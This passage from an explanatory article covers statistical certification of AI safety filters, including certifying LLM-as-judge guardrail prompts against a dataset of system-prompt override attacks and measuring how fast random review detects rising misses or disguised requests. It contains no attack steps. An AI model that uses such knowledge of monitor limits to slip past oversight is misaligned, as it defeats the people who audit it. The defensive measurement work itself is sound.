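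The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks for more statistical evidence. Its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In the main trial, the program missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, or 12.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 18%. The FDA sets no single maximum error rate, because the acceptable rate depends on what a device is for.

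Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limit and requires no confidence bound. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and EU negotiators have since provisionally agreed on a postponement.

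The clearest requirement for a bound comes from industrial safety, an older field. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from the safety standard IEC 61508. For the highest safety level, software that acts only on demand needs a record of 300,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 460,000 for 99%. By the rule of three, the first figure limits the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 demands. However, the table is in an advisory annex, and the aviation standard DO-178C deliberately omits guidance on such methods.

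| Scheme | What it asks for | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Miss rate at a fixed false match rate | No |
| FDA guidance on diagnostic tests | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals | Yes, as a recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, declared to users | No |
| IEC 61508, advisory annex | A number of demands without failure | Yes |
| Common Criteria | Conformity with listed requirements | No error rate at all |

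### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The filter's certificate covers a threshold that the developers fixed before the test. They may prefer to use labelled data to find out how high the threshold can go. Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2021, lets them do this and still get a valid limit on the error rate. The developers first choose a maximum error rate L and a maximum probability α of certifying a threshold whose error rate exceeds L.

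1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data, a labelled random sample that played no part in training.
2. For each setting, count the errors k among the n calibration items. Calculate F(k; n, L), the probability of k errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly L.
3. Accept settings by a rule that has at most probability α of accepting any setting with a true rate above L. With m candidates, the Bonferroni rule accepts those for which F is at most α/m.
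4. Deploy any accepted setting, such as the one with the fewest false alarms. If the rule accepts none, certify nothing.

With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the calibration sample, every accepted setting has a true error rate of at most L. This guarantee requires calibration items drawn independently from the deployment distribution.

Because thresholds have a natural order, the developers can test each one at the full α instead of dividing α among them. They start with the lowest threshold, which misses the fewest harmful requests, then move upward and stop at the first failure. They can accept an unsafe threshold only if they accept the first unsafe one, and the probability of that is at most α.

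Suppose the developers want a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence and have 1,000 harmful calibration requests. F is 2.9% for four misses and 6.6% for five, so a threshold passes if the filter misses at most four requests. If the filter misses 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 requests at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, they can deploy it at 0.4. The Bonferroni rule for nine thresholds would allow only two misses, so they would have to use 0.2.

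Conformal risk control, a related method, gives a weaker guarantee. It applies when the loss on each item never rises as the setting becomes stricter, and when no loss exceeds a known maximum B. The developers choose the least strict setting for which

(n × average calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ L.

For misses, each loss is 0 or 1, so the condition is (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ L. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next item is at most L, averaged over both the new item and the calibration sample.

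With 1,000 harmful requests and a limit of 1%, this method allows nine misses instead of four. If no two requests have the same score, the chosen threshold's true miss rate will exceed 1% in about 46% of repeated calibrations. That may suit a company that recalibrates hundreds of filters and cares about their average miss rate, but a certificate for one filter needs the guarantee of Learn then Test.

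### Certifying the instructions of a language model

Some classifiers have no threshold to adjust. For example, a general-purpose language model can act as a filter if its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, restricts its answers to BLOCK or ALLOW. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn then Test to the choice of prompt. Its simpler procedure, CPS, works as follows.

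1. Generate 20 candidate prompts from training data.
2. Run each on separate certification data and calculate an exact binomial limit on its miss rate, allowing each prompt a twentieth of the total risk.
3. Keep the prompts whose limits are within the permitted rate.
4. Deploy the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

With a total risk of 10%, the deployed prompt's true miss rate is within the permitted rate with probability at least 90%. The correction for 20 candidates makes small datasets hard to use. One dataset of attempts to override a system's instructions had 149 attacks for certification, and a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) to be certified at a permitted rate of 10%. CPS certified no prompt at that rate on this dataset with either of the two language models tested.

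A second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. To keep the guarantee valid, it accesses the certification data only through a version of the reusable holdout. Across two language models, two datasets and permitted miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 cases, while CRISP found one in every case. All certified prompts stayed within their limits on unused test data.

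Jawad and colleagues also split one dataset at random 50 times and ran CRISP at two permitted miss rates. It issued 99 certificates, and the measured miss rate was within the limit every time. The splits drew on the same pool of examples, so their results are not independent, but the method looks cautious.

That caution reduces the share of harmless inputs that pass. With one of the models, the prompt certified for a 10% miss rate passed only 58% of them, compared with 86% for the prompt certified for 30%. Both limits are far above the rates of rare errors. With 20 candidates and the same total risk, certifying a limit of 0.1% would require about 5,300 attacks without a miss. The certificate does not cover attackers who make repeated attempts, and it can fail if the provider of a hosted model changes that model.

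### Passing uncertain cases to people

People can also review the classifier's uncertain cases. Suppose reviewers check the top-scoring 1% of requests the filter passes, which contains 80 of the 100 daily misses. That is 99,800 requests a day, or work for about 104 full-time reviewers. If they recognise 90% of the misses they see, they catch 72, and the miss rate of the whole system falls from 10% to 2.8%. The other 20 misses never reach reviewers because their scores are too low.

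Learn then Test can set the threshold that determines which cases a classifier decides and which it defers. The error rate then applies only to the cases it decides, and only those count towards the size of the calibration sample, so few may remain for a rare class.

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system of this kind on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted from the facts of each case whether the court had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it had in 89.8% of cases. Saka repeatedly split the cases in half, using one half to set confidence thresholds and the other to test them. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate among automatically decided cases below 5%. On average, the system decided 14% of cases itself and was right on 96.8% of those. An untuned version decided 29% and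 was right on 85.9%.

The limit held for the common class, with violations in only 1.5% of the random divisions. For cases without a violation, the measured error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of them. Half the data contains only about 51 such cases. Even if the system decided all 51 correctly, the exact limit on its error rate would be 5.7%, because certifying 5% takes 59 cases without an error. (Saka puts the number of rare cases at about 75 and gives a limit of 7% for 25 cases without an error, where the exact limit is 11%.)

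Too few examples should not by themselves produce false certificates, because a valid procedure would have declined to decide cases of this class automatically. Some of the 46% may be due to chance in the test halves, where a single error among fewer than 20 decided cases puts the error rate above 5%. The rest suggests that the procedure released thresholds that the calibration data could not support.

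### Random review after release

After release, the operator can keep testing the filter by reviewing a random sample of the requests it passes. Reviewing 10,000 a day takes about 83 hours of work, or ten people. At the original rate of 100 misses a day, the reviewers would find one miss every ten days.

The operator will want to check the results continually, but an ordinary 95% limit is valid for only one planned calculation. If the operator recalculates it after every item forever, it is almost certain to be too low at some point. A confidence sequence, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, instead gives a limit after each item, with at least a 95% probability that none of the limits is too low.

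As long as a review has found no errors, the rule of three already has this property. If the true error rate is p, the limit 3/n can be too low only if the review goes through more than about 3/p items without finding an error, which has a probability of at most 5%. Once the review finds an error, the operator needs a more general method.

1. Before the review, spread weights that sum to 1 over the possible error rates, with more weight on the likelier ones.
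2. After each item, calculate the probability of all the results so far under each rate, and take the weighted average.
3. For each candidate rate, divide this average by the probability of the results under that rate.
4. Exclude a candidate permanently once its ratio reaches 20. The limit is the highest rate that remains.

For the true rate, the ratio starts at 1 and has an expected value of 1 at every later time. By Ville's inequality (1939), such a ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The true rate therefore has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out, however often the operator looks and whatever the weights were, although poor weights make the limit wider.

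Suppose the operator chooses weights that decline exponentially, with an average rate of 1 in 100,000, and finds 10 misses among the first 1 million reviewed requests. The confidence sequence gives a limit of about 222 misses a day. A single planned calculation would have given 169, so the freedom to check at any time raises the limit by about a third.

### How long a doubling takes to detect

The same idea provides an alarm. To test whether misses have doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the operator compares how probable the review results are at the two rates. With 10,000 reviews a day, the expected number of misses found is 0.1 a day at the old rate and 0.2 at the new one. If the review has found k misses after t days, the ratio of the two probabilities is

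2^k × e^(−0.1t).

Each miss doubles the ratio, and each day reduces it by about 10%. If the operator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% if the miss rate stays at its old value.

After the rate doubles, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 − 0.1, or about 0.039, a day. Detection occurs when the logarithm reaches ln 20, about 3.0, though the last miss may take it up to ln 2 above that. If the rate doubles when the review begins, detection therefore takes 78 to 95 days on average. In that time the filter passes 7,800 to 9,500 more harmful requests than it would have at the old rate.

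A doubling that happens later takes longer to detect, because the ratio has usually fallen well below 1 by then. The operator can instead start a new ratio every day and raise the alarm when the sum of the ratios reaches 1,000. False alarms are then at least 1,000 days apart on average, and a doubling takes at most about 200 days to detect on average, whenever it happens.

Reviewing more of the highest-scoring passed requests detects some changes faster. If half of the 10,000 daily reviews go to the top-scoring 1%, reviewers find about four misses a day in that group, and the operator can detect a doubling of those misses in two or three days. But if people discover a way to disguise requests that adds 100 low-scoring misses a day, the operator needs 7 to 12 weeks to detect the change from the other half of the reviews, even with a test designed for a change of exactly that size.

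If a better filter misses only one harmful request a day, detecting a doubling of that rate with 10,000 random reviews a day takes more than 21 years, which is impractical. All the detection times given here for random review double if reviewers recognise only half the misses. Monitoring can therefore extend a certificate for errors as common as the original filter's misses, but for much rarer errors it mainly catches large changes.

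### Whether an update voids the certificate

Daniels and Tudor hold that a statistical claim is valid only for the tested software version on the same hardware, and that a new release requires a new test. This is the right starting point for a classifier that learns from data, since retraining can change its answer on any input.

Applied strictly, the rule gives operators a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed. Patel describes operators of certified products who must choose between installing a security patch, which takes them outside the certificate, and keeping a version with a known weakness. The filter's operator would face the same choice after discovering a new disguise. Patel also describes how operators leave the certified configuration without warning, through small, reasonable changes to settings. Recording the filter's version and threshold with every decision would at least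 make such changes visible.

Regulators allow some planned updates without a new review. A US manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a device and the tests for them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

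For the filter, the developers can often extend the old limit with little extra work by running both versions on the same traffic. The new version can add misses only among the requests that the old one flagged and the new one passes. If there are 500 of these a day, reviewers can label all 5,000 from a ten-day period in about 42 hours. If none is harmful, the new version has added no misses among roughly 10,000 harmful requests, so by the rule of three the miss rate has increased by at most 0.03 percentage points. The new version's miss rate is then at most about 16.4% plus 0.03 points, with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low.

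This comparison assumes that the reviewers recognise harmful requests and that the old certificate is still valid for current traffic. Lowering the certified limit on the error rate requires a fresh sample, as it does after any repair.
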